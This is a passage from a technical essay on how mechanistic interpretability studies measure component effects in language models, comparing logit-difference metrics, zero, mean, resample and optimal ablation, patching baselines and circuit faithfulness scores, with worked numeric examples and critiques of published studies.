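Without X, the model switches from A to B, but the comparison with the average wrong answer doesn't change, because the fall in C and D offsets the rise in B. If we compare with C alone, the model even seems to have improved. Without Y, the comparison with the average wrong answer rises by 2 although almost nothing has happened, since D was never close to being the model's answer.

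Only a comparison with the strongest wrong answer always shows whether the model prefers the correct one, because that logit difference is positive exactly when the correct answer ranks first. However, an intervention can change which wrong answer is strongest. The metric then compares different pairs of tokens before and after the intervention, and an analyst can't split it into contributions from individual components. Comparisons with a fixed wrong answer, or with the average of the wrong answers, don't have this problem. One compromise is to keep using the wrong answer that was strongest in the unaltered run. All three pairwise differences are still worth checking, because ablating something other than X could have brought C to the top.

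Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, measured the change in the correct answer's logit minus the change in the average logit of all four options. They told Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to answer MMLU questions as, for instance, a "good student" or an "Asian student", and selected questions that one persona answered correctly and another incorrectly. They then patched components from the correct run into the incorrect one. They chose their metric to catch components that help the correct answer by lowering the wrong ones, which they say a "simple logit difference" would overlook. They apparently mean the change in the correct answer's own logit, since a logit difference in the usual sense does register a fall in the wrong answer that it subtracts.

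Poonia and Jain's average includes the correct answer, so their metric is three quarters of what it would be with only the three wrong answers. (With K candidates, the factor is (K − 1)/K.) This doesn't change how components rank, but it matters when comparing raw effects between papers. More importantly, the average gives equal weight to the wrong answer the model actually gave and the two it may never have come close to giving. They also recorded whether patching made the correct answer the highest of the four, which depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer.

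Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, show how far the average can be from the model's choice. They asked Gemma 3 27B to rate its confidence in its own answers by naming a class such as "Almost certain". The reference answer was the class the model named in the clean run, rather than a correct answer. The metric subtracted the average logit of the other classes from the logit of the reference class. They preferred this to probability because the model's computations are linear in the logits until the final softmax.

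On questions where the model's confidence had been high, they then replaced the internal representation of its answer with an average taken from other trials. The logit difference fell to nearly zero, but on every trial the model named a class other than its original one, typically the lowest. A difference of zero therefore meant that the original class was about average among the alternatives and another class had already overtaken it, not that the model was undecided between two classes.

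Alongside the logit difference, Kumaran and colleagues reported how often the first token changed and how far the stated confidence moved. The distance moved reflects the order of the classes, which no average over classes can do. Moving from the highest class to the one below it is a much smaller change than moving to the lowest.

### Answer sets of unequal size

Sometimes several answers are correct. Zhang and Nanda also compared metrics on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 45 makes sense. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which introduced the task, added up the probabilities of all later years and subtracted those of the remaining years. This difference averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

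For the same task, Zhang and Nanda defined the logit difference as the sum of the logits of the years above the starting year minus the sum of the logits of the years below it. If the starting year is 45, there are 54 later years (46 to 99) and 45 earlier ones (00 to 44). A component that adds 1 to every logit in the vocabulary therefore raises this metric by 54 − 45 = 9 without changing any probability.

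For a starting year YY, the rise is 99 − 2 × YY, which ranges from +95 for the year 02 to −97 for 98. If the prompts cover these starting years evenly, the rises and falls nearly cancel, averaging −1, but they add much variation between prompts. A sample with more early starting years would give such a component a positive score.

Setting the average logit over the vocabulary to zero would not remove a shift that affects only the years. A head that raised the logits of all two-digit years by 1 would still add about 9 to the metric when the starting year is 45. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference because it excludes the counterpart of this head, which raises the logits of all names.

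It is unclear whether this affected Zhang and Nanda's results. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing the starting year with 01, they found five heads using logit difference: 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.4 (written as layer.head). They found three of these using probability and four using KL divergence. Head 10.4 appeared only with logit difference, and it is the only one of the five that they do not list among the heads found in earlier studies. Its score might partly reflect a shift shared by all years, or the head might have a real effect that the other metrics did not detect. Splitting the score by starting year would help distinguish these explanations, because a shared shift would help for early starting years and hurt for late ones.

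Several methods compare the two sets without this problem. The table shows how each responds for the starting year 45, counting the years above and below it.

| Later years minus earlier years | Every token +1 | Every two-digit year +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of logits | +9 | +9 |
| Average logit | 0 | 0 |
| Log of summed probabilities | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of probabilities | 0 | grows in size, unless the years already hold all the probability |

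These shifts affect neither the average nor the log-sum, but the two weight the years differently. An average of logits gives the year 99 as much weight as the year 46, while a log-sum gives likely years the most weight. The original study found that GPT-2's probabilities drop for years more than 15 to 20 after the start year, so many of the later years contribute little to the model's answer.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) used a log-sum to study how models judge moral questions. The metric takes the log of the total probability of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", and subtracts the same quantity for "Unacceptable", "unacceptable", "No" and "no". The softmax denominator cancels, as it does for two single tokens. Shi preferred this to a difference in probabilities because the model gave "Acceptable" a probability below 0.1 on 59% of the benchmark examples, where changes in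 probability would have been negligible.

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the difference between two sets' log-sums, even if the sets differ in size. Both of Shi's sets contain four tokens. If the sizes differ, the larger set has a fixed advantage. With 54 later years, 45 earlier ones and equal logits throughout, the log-sum difference is log(54/45), or 0.18, and it stays there when every logit rises by the same amount.

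The log-sum difference can still change when a component shifts only some members of each set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Yes" holds 90% of the probability in the acceptance set and "No" holds 10% of the probability in the rejection set. A component that adds the same amount, 2, to the logits of both words then raises the log-sum difference by 1.42. The increase correctly reflects that acceptance as a whole has become more likely relative to rejection, but it doesn't show that the component distinguishes acceptable actions from unacceptable ones.

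### Answers of several tokens

Answers that differ in length cause the same problem. The usual score for an answer of several tokens is the sum of its tokens' scores. If those scores are raw logits, adding c to every logit adds c × n to the score of an n-token answer. The gap between a correct answer of 12 tokens and a wrong one of 8 would grow by 4c, even though no probability changes.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) found an error in published results for DoLa, a method for making models more factual. DoLa scores each token by how much its log probability changes between an earlier layer and the last one. The original evaluation added up these scores without first turning them into probabilities with softmax. The scores were all positive, so each extra token raised an answer's total. This improved DoLa's results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite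 common misconceptions, because in several cases the right answer was also the longest.

Da Silva and colleagues left out DoLa to show that length alone could produce such gains. They took the ordinary logits of the last layer, shifted them so that all were positive, added 20 and skipped the softmax. The next table gives the share of questions on which the single correct answer scored highest, for five of the ten models.

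| Model | Ordinary probabilities | Logits with 20 added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.257 | 0.318 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.285 | 0.335 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.251 | 0.344 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.350 | 0.334 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.442 | 0.404 |

The score rose for the seven smaller models and fell for the three largest, whose ordinary scores were mostly higher. On the benchmark's two other measures, which allow several correct answers, scores rose for all ten models. With the meaningless constant, Llama 7B scored 0.318, the same as with DoLa using proper probabilities. With softmax in place, DoLa improved most of the other models little or not at all. The comparison both removes the softmax and adds a constant, so the gains are not due to the added 20 alone.

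Softmax at each token removes the effect of the constant, but summed log probabilities still tend to favour short answers, because log probabilities are never positive and each further token can only lower the sum. For circuit analysis, it is simpler to choose answers that differ in their first token and compare the logits there. Kumaran and colleagues did this when they reworded their confidence classes so that each began with a different token.

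## Choosing the intervention and the baseline

A metric can only measure the effects of what the intervention changes. If a head raises the logits of all names equally in two matched prompts, patching between them misses it under any metric. Mean ablation also misses the head if its output never varies. Zero ablation and direct logit attribution both detect it.

The table extends this to all three kinds of effect, using invented components that add 2 to a logit. There are two candidate answers, A and B, and the data are counterbalanced. The first row gives what the analyst reads off, and the other rows give the change in the logits.

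| Intervention | Common shift (both +2) | Fixed preference (A always +2) | Task-dependent (correct answer +2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | both +2 | A +2 | correct +2 |
| Zero ablation | both −2 | A −2 | correct −2 |
| Mean ablation over the task's prompts | none | none | correct −1, wrong +1 |
| Patching from a matched prompt with the other answer | none | none | correct −2, wrong +2 |
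| Patching from a prompt on which the component is inactive | both −2 | A −2 | correct −2 |

For the task-dependent component, zero ablation and mean ablation both lower the logit difference by 2, but patching from a prompt with the other answer lowers it by 4. Raw effects from different interventions are therefore not comparable.

The last row matters because few real components have a constant output. A head might raise the logits of names only when the prompt contains names. Swapping "John" and "Mary" doesn't change its output, but a corrupted prompt without names may stop it from raising those logits, and the bias then appears in the results. An analyst can use this effect by patching between a multiple-choice question and the same question without options, which should help locate whatever makes the model answer with a letter.

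Random noise gives less control over what changes. Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name in the indirect-object task and measured the attention of the heads that copy a name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name an average attention of 0.58. With noise, they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. Restoring the earlier heads that steer them recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 when the names were swapped instead. The noise apparently disturbed more than the information about which name to give.

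### What each ablation removes

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a reference set of prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A bias towards certain answers that is constant across prompts is entirely in the average, so mean ablation keeps it.

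The result of mean ablation therefore depends on the reference set. If the set consists of multiple-choice questions, the component's average output includes any constant push towards the answer letters, so mean ablation preserves it. If the set consists of ordinary web text, the average probably includes little of that push, so mean ablation removes most of it, much as zero ablation would. Mean ablation can also introduce a preference if the reference set is unbalanced. For example, if A is correct on 80% of the prompts and B on the rest, a component that adds 2 to the correct answer's logit has an average output of +1.6 for A and +0.4 for B. Mean ablation replaces this task-dependent contribution with a fixed preference of 1.2 for A.

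Resample ablation, which takes the replacement from another prompt, needs several draws, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains, and averages their effects, whereas mean ablation applies a single average replacement. Whether this difference matters depends on the metric. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two answers have any probability, that the rest of the model gives the correct one a logit lead of 1, and that a head adds 2 to the correct answer's logit.

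| | Logit difference | P(correct) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 3 | 0.953 | 100% |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 0.731 | 100% |
| Resample ablation, averaged | 1 | 0.611 | 50% |

Resampling leaves the logit difference at 3 on half of the draws and lowers it to −1 on the other half. The average is 1, the same as with mean ablation, but the average probability and accuracy are different.

Zero ablation is the simplest choice, but the component may never output zero normally, and later components may respond to it abnormally. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation required keeping more components in the circuit than mean ablation, and attributed the difference to this kind of disruption. Another possible reason is that zero ablation removes constant information that mean ablation preserves, so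 the circuit has to supply it.

*Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation, partly because the versions of mean ablation it tried often showed little difference between groups of heads. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads, as tested by removing them completely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments and then repeats them with mean ablation, which seems safer.

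### How much the verdict depends on the method

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared six methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. Their own method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with whichever constant disturbs the full model's predictions least. They compared it with zero, mean and resample ablation, and with counterfactual ablation, which uses the component's output on the same sentence with random names. (The sixth method used the average over such sentences.)

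| Method | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this method's, for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation had about nine times the effect of optimal ablation. It also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation.

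Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can do harm: deletion, which removes information about the current prompt, and spoofing, which gives later components misleading information. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any effect beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

This reasoning suits a study of how the model distinguishes "Mary" from "John", but it excludes constant biases by definition. If a head always raises all names by the same amount, the least disruptive constant is the head's own output. Optimal ablation would therefore give the head zero importance, and the whole effect of zero ablation would count as spoofing. But an analyst asking why the model gives a name at all may want to measure that effect. Li and Janson measured the damage by KL divergence, which is sensitive to shifts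 shared by all names, so some of the large effects of zero ablation could come from removing real biases.

A 2026 experiment on Gemma 2 2B shows that the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. The experiment examined a feature (a pattern of internal activity extracted by a separately trained network) that responded to repeated words and phrases. Zeroing the output of one attention head in layer 12 cut the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that the head drove it. Replacing the output with its average raised the activity by 7%. The head's average output may matter to the feature, or zeroing it may have disrupted the model. The experiment covered one layer of one model and did not try resample ablation, which might have helped explain the difference.

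Two implementations of the same ablation can give different results. An attention layer combines its heads' outputs by multiplying them by a projection matrix, so zeroing part of the layer's final output doesn't isolate one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) used a copying task to compare this mistake with zeroing the head's output before the projection. The two versions' effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

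Other methods agree more closely. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) tested 1,024 heads on nine tasks, using both mean ablation and patching from counterfactual prompts. For each task, it took ten heads selected by a separate scoring method and counted how many were among the 100 heads with the largest effects on the loss. In one version of the model, 31 of the 90 selections were in the top 100 under mean ablation and 32 under patching. In another version, the figures were 46 and 39. Similar totals don't prove that the same heads were in the top 100 under both methods. Both methods also leave a head's constant output in place, so their agreement is not evidence about constant biases.

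### Direct and total effects

Ablation and patching normally measure a component's total effect, including any effect through later components, whereas direct logit attribution measures only its direct effect on the logits. A head can create an output-side bias without writing to the answer logits itself, by causing a later head to raise them.

Lieberum and colleagues found a clear case of an indirect contribution in Chinchilla, though the component helps choose the answer rather than contributing to a bias. Head L24 H18 (layer 24, head 18) has a small direct effect but a large total effect, so an analysis of direct effects alone would have greatly understated its role. It attends to the text of the correct option and carries information from there to the last position, where the correct letter heads use it to decide which label to attend to. When the researchers patched L24 H18's output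 only into the inputs of the correct letter heads, those heads' attention moved strongly towards the correct letter.

However, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. By simple arithmetic, the total effects should be larger. If a head adds 2 to the correct letter's logit, its direct effect is 1.5 relative to the average of the four letters. Patching in the head's output from a question with a different answer moves the 2 from the old letter to the new one, which raises the new letter by 2 relative to the average. The researchers suggest that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, or that mixing activations from two prompts may have had unintended effects.

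Later components can also compensate for a missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backup replaces about 70% of the lost contribution, so a total effect can be well below what the component normally supplies. Lieberum and colleagues suspected backup in their results too. Total effects varied widely between prompts, and nearly all of the 45 components they had selected had negative total effects when B was correct. They decided not to use these measurements to remove components from their list. Splitting direct effects by correct letter can't show whether later layers cancel a preference.

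### Scoring a whole circuit

To test a circuit, an analyst usually ablates everything outside it and measures how much of the full model's logit difference remains. The simplest score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. A fixed preference for certain answers can badly distort this score.

Suppose the full model's logit difference (correct minus wrong) is s + b when A is correct and s − b when B is correct, where s is the task-dependent part and b is a fixed preference for A. The table uses invented components whose contributions add, with s = 2 and b = 1. It assumes that zero ablation removes everything outside the circuit.

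| | Full model | Circuit with only the bias | Circuit with only the task-dependent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, A correct | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Logit difference, B correct | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Score on A prompts | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| Score on B prompts | 100% | −100% | 200% |
| Ratio of the averages | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Average of the ratios | 100% | −33% | 133% |

A circuit that does nothing but favour A appears to explain a third of the model's behaviour when A is the correct answer to every test prompt. Averaging the logit differences over counterbalanced prompts before dividing gives the correct score for both circuits. If A were correct on 80% of the prompts, the circuit that favours A would still score 0.6 / 2.6, or 23%.

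The average of the ratios is wrong even on counterbalanced data, because it gives too much weight to prompts where the full model's logit difference is small. For the task-dependent circuit, the average equals s² / (s² − b²), which grows without limit as b approaches s and would be 1,026% at b = 1.9.

Subtracting a suitable baseline removes the bias from each prompt's score. Suppose every clean prompt has a corrupted partner with the other answer, and the analyst replaces the output of each component outside the circuit with its output on the partner prompt. The score is then normalised recovery, calculated with the circuit's run instead of the patched run.

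The clean, corrupted and patched runs must all use the same logit difference, such as A minus B when A is correct in the clean run. Let s be the task-dependent component's contribution and b the bias component's. The clean run gives s + b = 3, and the corrupted run, where B is correct, gives −s + b = −1. The gap between them is (s + b) − (−s + b) = 2s = 4, so b cancels. Patching only the bias component from the clean run into the corrupted run leaves the logit difference at −1, a score of 0%. Patching only the task-dependent component raises it to 3, a score of 100%. The scores are the same if B is correct in the clean run instead. These results assume that the bias is equal in both prompts and that the components' contributions add without interacting.

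In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit retained 87% of the full model's logit difference. They replaced the output of everything outside it with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names, and divided one average logit difference by another. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied this procedure one choice at a time:

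- Ablating individual connections rather than whole components raised the score substantially. At the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components.
- Ablating at all token positions, rather than only those outside the specified ones, lowered the score.
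- Using more sentences to calculate the averages raised it.
- Averaging each prompt's ratio, rather than dividing the two averages, also raised it substantially.

Scores on single prompts included outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Very small logit differences in the full model would produce such values, whether or not a preference for certain names made them small. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit scored higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, so the balance between sentence patterns also affects the result.

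Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, and show this with a tiny transformer built to follow a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are x. One of the transformer's connections carries only information about position, which is the same on every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resample ablation leaves it intact, so the connection can be left out. An earlier study had tested three search algorithms that used resample ablation against a "true" circuit based on zero ablation, and the algorithms had seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation for both, and had all three algorithms work on connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

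For the indirect-object task, the recommended choice is zero ablation if the analysis should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if it takes that decision as given. Mean ablation suits the second case only if the mean comes from prompts that call for a name.

### What recent benchmarks use

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. It uses patching from counterfactual prompts and subtracts a baseline from the score. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The metric is the logit difference between the correct answers to the original and the counterfactual prompt, and the baseline is the model with every component patched.

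The benchmark measures this score for circuits of different sizes and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. CPR is the area under the curve and rewards methods that find components which help the correct answer. CMD is the area between the curve and 1 and rewards circuits whose logit difference matches the full model's. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding components that work against the correct answer.

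When the counterfactual only reorders the options, a fixed preference for one letter cancels, as in the example above. However, some of the benchmark's multiple-choice counterfactuals use different answer symbols. Suppose the original options are A to D, the counterfactual options are Q to T, and the correct answers are A and Q. A component that raises whichever letters appear as options will raise A in one run and Q in the other. It then gets credit under the logit difference between A and Q, although it doesn't distinguish right options from wrong ones. Mueller and colleagues make the related point that if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

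*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition that used the same benchmark. The results include two versions of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection. One version is based on mean ablation and the other on counterfactual prompts. The counterfactual version had the better CMD in all 11 combinations of model and task. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, for example, it scored 0.03 and the mean-ablation version scored 0.29, where 0 is best.

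But the benchmark also tests circuits with counterfactual patching, which may favour methods that also use it to find circuits. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, the mean-ablation version identified the circuit's connections slightly better than the counterfactual version, scoring 0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect. The difference is small and comes from a single model, but it suggests that part of the counterfactual version's advantage on the benchmark comes from being tested with the same kind of patching.

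*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still uses the benchmark's approach, reporting CMD with counterfactual patching for Llama 3.1. As with the joint patching of Chinchilla's 45 components, even a perfect score doesn't mean that the circuit could produce a letter without the rest of the model.

A high score does not always apply to the exact circuit an analyst has drawn. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the selected connections with keeping every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected. Keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Miller and colleagues had earlier found that testing individual connections gave the higher score for the indirect-object circuit. Neither test is consistently more lenient across these two studies, which differ in task, model and metric.

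## When logit difference overstates a contribution

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. A head that raises the logits of all names equally does not change the logit difference. The metric is also continuous, so it can measure a component's partial contribution even when the component is too weak to change which token ranks first. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, since this takes little computation compared with running the model, but when the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

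They also argue that logit difference suits the way transformers add up their components' outputs. A component adds a vector to the residual stream, so it can easily add 1 to a logit difference. It can't easily multiply the difference by 1.5 or raise a probability by 20 percentage points, because either change depends on what all the other components have added. *Beyond Patching*, from November 2026, still describes the gap in logit difference between clean and corrupted runs as the canonical measure of signal strength in this kind of circuit analysis.

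A component can raise the logit difference without helping the model work out the answer. It may favour an answer that happens to be correct on most of the prompts, damage the model, lower the wrong answer's logit without raising the right one's, or rescale all the logits.

### A fixed preference on unbalanced data

Suppose a task has two answers, A is correct on 80% of the prompts, and a component always adds 2 to A's logit. The logit difference rises by 2 on 80% of the prompts and falls by 2 on the rest, so its mean rises by 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. A component that always adds 1.2 to the correct answer's logit has the same mean effect.

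| Component | A correct (80%) | B correct (20%) | Mean over prompts | Mean of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adds 2 to A | +2 | −2 | +1.2 | 0 |
| Adds 1.2 to the correct answer | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

Averaging the results separately for each correct answer shows the preference, and weighting the two averages equally removes it from the overall mean. This needs no new prompts, but the estimate will be noisy if one group is small. If there are K candidates and the metric subtracts the average logit of the wrong answers, a preference of size b for an answer that is correct on a share p of the prompts adds b(Kp − 1)/(K − 1) to the unweighted mean, which is zero only when p = 1/K.

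Filtering can unbalance the data by accident. Some analyses, including the one in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, use only questions that the model answered correctly, and a model that prefers A gets more of the A questions right. If it answers 90% of the A prompts and 50% of the B prompts correctly, a balanced dataset becomes 64% A after filtering, and a component that favours A by 2 logits on every prompt gets an average logit difference of 0.57. Balancing the data after filtering is therefore safer than balancing it before.

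At the opposite extreme, A was never correct in the test questions Li and Gao used to study GPT-2. They measured how much each MLP layer added directly to A's logit, minus what it added to the correct letter's. The layers that most favoured A came late in each model, such as layer 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small and layer 20 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium (counting from 0). From these layers they took the ten neurons with the largest outputs and kept those that favoured A over the correct letter by more than 4. The neuron they found in GPT-2 Medium also promotes "a", "an" and "another", so it may have more to do with the indefinite article than with multiple-choice questions.

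On such data, the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of A makes this neuron appear to work against the correct answer. The difference can also wrongly suggest that a component supports the correct answer. Li and Gao found that the last one or two layers of each model favoured the correct letter over A, and they describe these layers as failing to correct the bias completely. But since A was never correct, a layer that always lowers A would give the same result. Questions made of random characters or words provide better evidence of a fixed preference because they have no right answer. The models, especially GPT-2 Large and XL, still tended to choose A on these questions.

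Li and Gao then edited neurons by subtracting the unembedding column for A from a neuron's output vector and adding eight times the column for "B/C/D/E". With one neuron edited, GPT-2 Large correctly answered between 96.7% and 100% of the questions in each dataset, although it had previously chosen A on these questions. That is implausibly high for a model that averaged 38.5% without the edit when the prompt included one solved example. Elsewhere in the paper, "B/C/D/E" stands for the correct letter. If it does here too, the edit itself supplied the correct answer. If it means all the other letters, the edit replaced one fixed preference with another, which couldn't produce such scores on questions with four or five options. Either way, the result doesn't show that removing the bias uncovered an ability to answer.

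Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, studied how models respond to different sets of option symbols. When they replaced A–D with i–iv, for example, the accuracy of Mistral-7B fell from 80.4% to 54.5% on RACE-Middle, a reading-comprehension benchmark. To find the attention heads responsible in Llama 2 7B, they patched heads between prompts that differed only in their symbols. They scored each head by what they call the logit difference, but their formula takes just one logit from each run:

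effect = (patched − reference) / (reference − corrupted)

The formula doesn't subtract a wrong answer's logit from the correct answer's, so it counts any increase that all the answers share. A head that raises the logits of all four Roman numerals whenever they label the options could score highly without favouring any option.

The two highest-scoring heads attend mainly to the option symbols, and Yang, Jian and Li see this narrow attention as a cause of the bias. But the correct letter heads in Chinchilla also attend to the option labels, so attention to symbols doesn't prove that a head is biased. One of the two heads in Llama 2 attended most to the symbol that the model went on to choose, as a correct letter head would. Heads can also select an option from its content, like the "decision heads" described in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), which attend mostly to the text of the options.

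Setting 32 high-scoring heads to zero changed the accuracy of Llama 2 7B as follows:

| Symbols | MMLU | RACE-Middle | RACE-High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–D | 36.5% → 34.5% | 46.9% → 43.7% | 39.4% → 40.8% |
| i–iv | 25.5% → 32.5% | 26.0% → 35.8% | 27.2% → 31.6% |
| 1–4 | 37.6% → 38.8% | 39.1% → 37.9% | 31.0% → 33.3% |
| x1–x4 | 39.1% → 36.0% | 49.5% → 46.7% | 41.2% → 42.2% |

Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks with Roman numerals, where it had started close to the 25% expected from guessing, but fell on two of the three with A–D. The heads seem to carry both useful information about the answer and a harmful bias, and neither their scores nor their attention separates the two.

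Components can also favour tokens other than option symbols. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in text. If the correct answers in a dataset are mostly more common words than the wrong ones, such a neuron will shift the mean logit difference even though it has nothing to do with the task. Using each pair of words twice, with a different one correct each time, cancels the shift if the neuron is equally active on both prompts.

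### Patches that only damage the model

In patching, the corrupted run usually strongly favours the wrong answer. A patch that only removes this preference still raises the logit difference. If the corrupted run has a logit difference of −3 and the clean run +3, a patch that brings it to 0 has a normalised recovery of 3/6, or 50%, even though the patched model favours neither answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that logit difference can overstate a contribution. Any patch that damages the model indiscriminately pushes its output towards a uniform distribution, which lowers the wrong answer's probability and so improves the logit difference. The next table uses invented numbers to compare such a patch with one that transfers half of the relevant information. "Mary" is the correct answer, and all tokens other than the two names have a combined softmax weight of e³ throughout.

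| | Corrupted | Clean | Half the information | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of "Mary" and "John" | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 3.5, 3.5 | 0, 0 |
| Logit difference | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised recovery | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| P("Mary") | 0.042 | 0.844 | 0.384 | 0.045 |
| Answer mass | 0.886 | 0.886 | 0.767 | 0.091 |

The logit difference can't distinguish the two patches, but the damaging one leaves P("Mary") almost unchanged and nearly eliminates the answer mass. A low answer mass isn't conclusive, since a patch could transfer information and also make both names less likely. Another check is to patch in the same component's output from an unrelated prompt. If this recovers as much as the clean run's output does, the effect has nothing to do with "Mary".

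A patch that damages the model can recover more than 50% of the logit difference. If the patch erases the model's preference between the two answers, the difference becomes 0 and the recovered fraction is −corrupted / (clean − corrupted), which depends on where the two runs start. For example, if a fixed preference for "John" moves the corrupted run to −5 and the clean run to +1, the patch recovers 5/6, or 83%. Ablation on the clean prompt has a similar problem, because breaking the model there can remove the whole logit difference and make the component look essential to choosing the answer.

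Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, gives a real example with a different metric. Alam asked two models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and counted a response as unfair if it chose one of the groups. Alam used a published method to select the attention heads that supposedly cause unfair responses. In one version of the experiment, zeroing these heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct seemed to reduce the rate of unfair responses by 0.127. But 31% of the responses had become impossible to classify as fair or unfair. Alam had set a limit of 20% and therefore excluded the result.

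A minimum answer mass could serve the same purpose in circuit analysis. Alam also ablated ten random sets of heads in each model, from the same layers as the selected heads. The resulting rates ranged from 0.641 to 1.000, so a comparison with only one random set would have been weak evidence about whether the selected heads were special.

### Lowering the wrong answer

Raising the correct answer's logit increases the logit difference as much as lowering the wrong answer's logit by the same amount. The example below starts from the same invented logits as the earlier comparison of four shifts, 2 for the correct answer and 1 for the wrong one.

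| | Before | Correct answer +2 | Wrong answer −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Restricted probability | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| P(correct) | 0.245 | 0.705 | 0.265 |
| P(wrong) | 0.090 | 0.035 | 0.013 |

When most of the probability is on tokens other than the two candidate answers, lowering the wrong answer's logit increases the logit difference but barely changes P(correct), because the wrong answer has little probability to redistribute. If the two candidates held all the probability, lowering the wrong answer's logit would have the same effect on P(correct) as raising the correct answer's logit by the same amount.

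Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits or log probabilities of the individual answers. A component that lowers every token's logit by 1 and also raises the correct answer's logit by 1 will seem only to suppress the wrong answer, unless the logits are first shifted to a mean of zero.

Suppressing a wrong answer can still be part of the computation if the suppressed token changes with the question. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that lowers the logit of any repeated name. The name it suppresses depends on the question, so it would be a mistake to leave the component out because the correct answer's logit doesn't change.

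However, the component may not be specific to the task. Its rule of favouring non-repeated names over repeated ones would push against the right answer in "John met Mary. John sat down. The man's name was". The rule helps on the indirect-object task because the wrong answer there is always the repeated name. A component can thus contribute to one task through behaviour that hurts performance on another, and only prompts outside the original task would reveal this.

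With several options, a component with a fixed preference can seem to be ruling out wrong answers. Suppose there are four answer options, a component always subtracts 2 from the logit of D, and the metric is the correct letter's logit minus the average logit of the wrong letters. The score rises by 0.67 whenever D is wrong, which on balanced data is three quarters of the time, and falls by 2 when D is correct. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some real models avoided D when the correct answer was moved through all four positions. D was always last, so the test could not show whether they avoided the letter or the position.

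### Changes of scale

The final normalisation step is an exception to the argument that a component can't easily multiply a logit difference. In GPT-2 this step is called LayerNorm and transforms the residual stream x at each position:

normalised stream = weights × (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x) + bias

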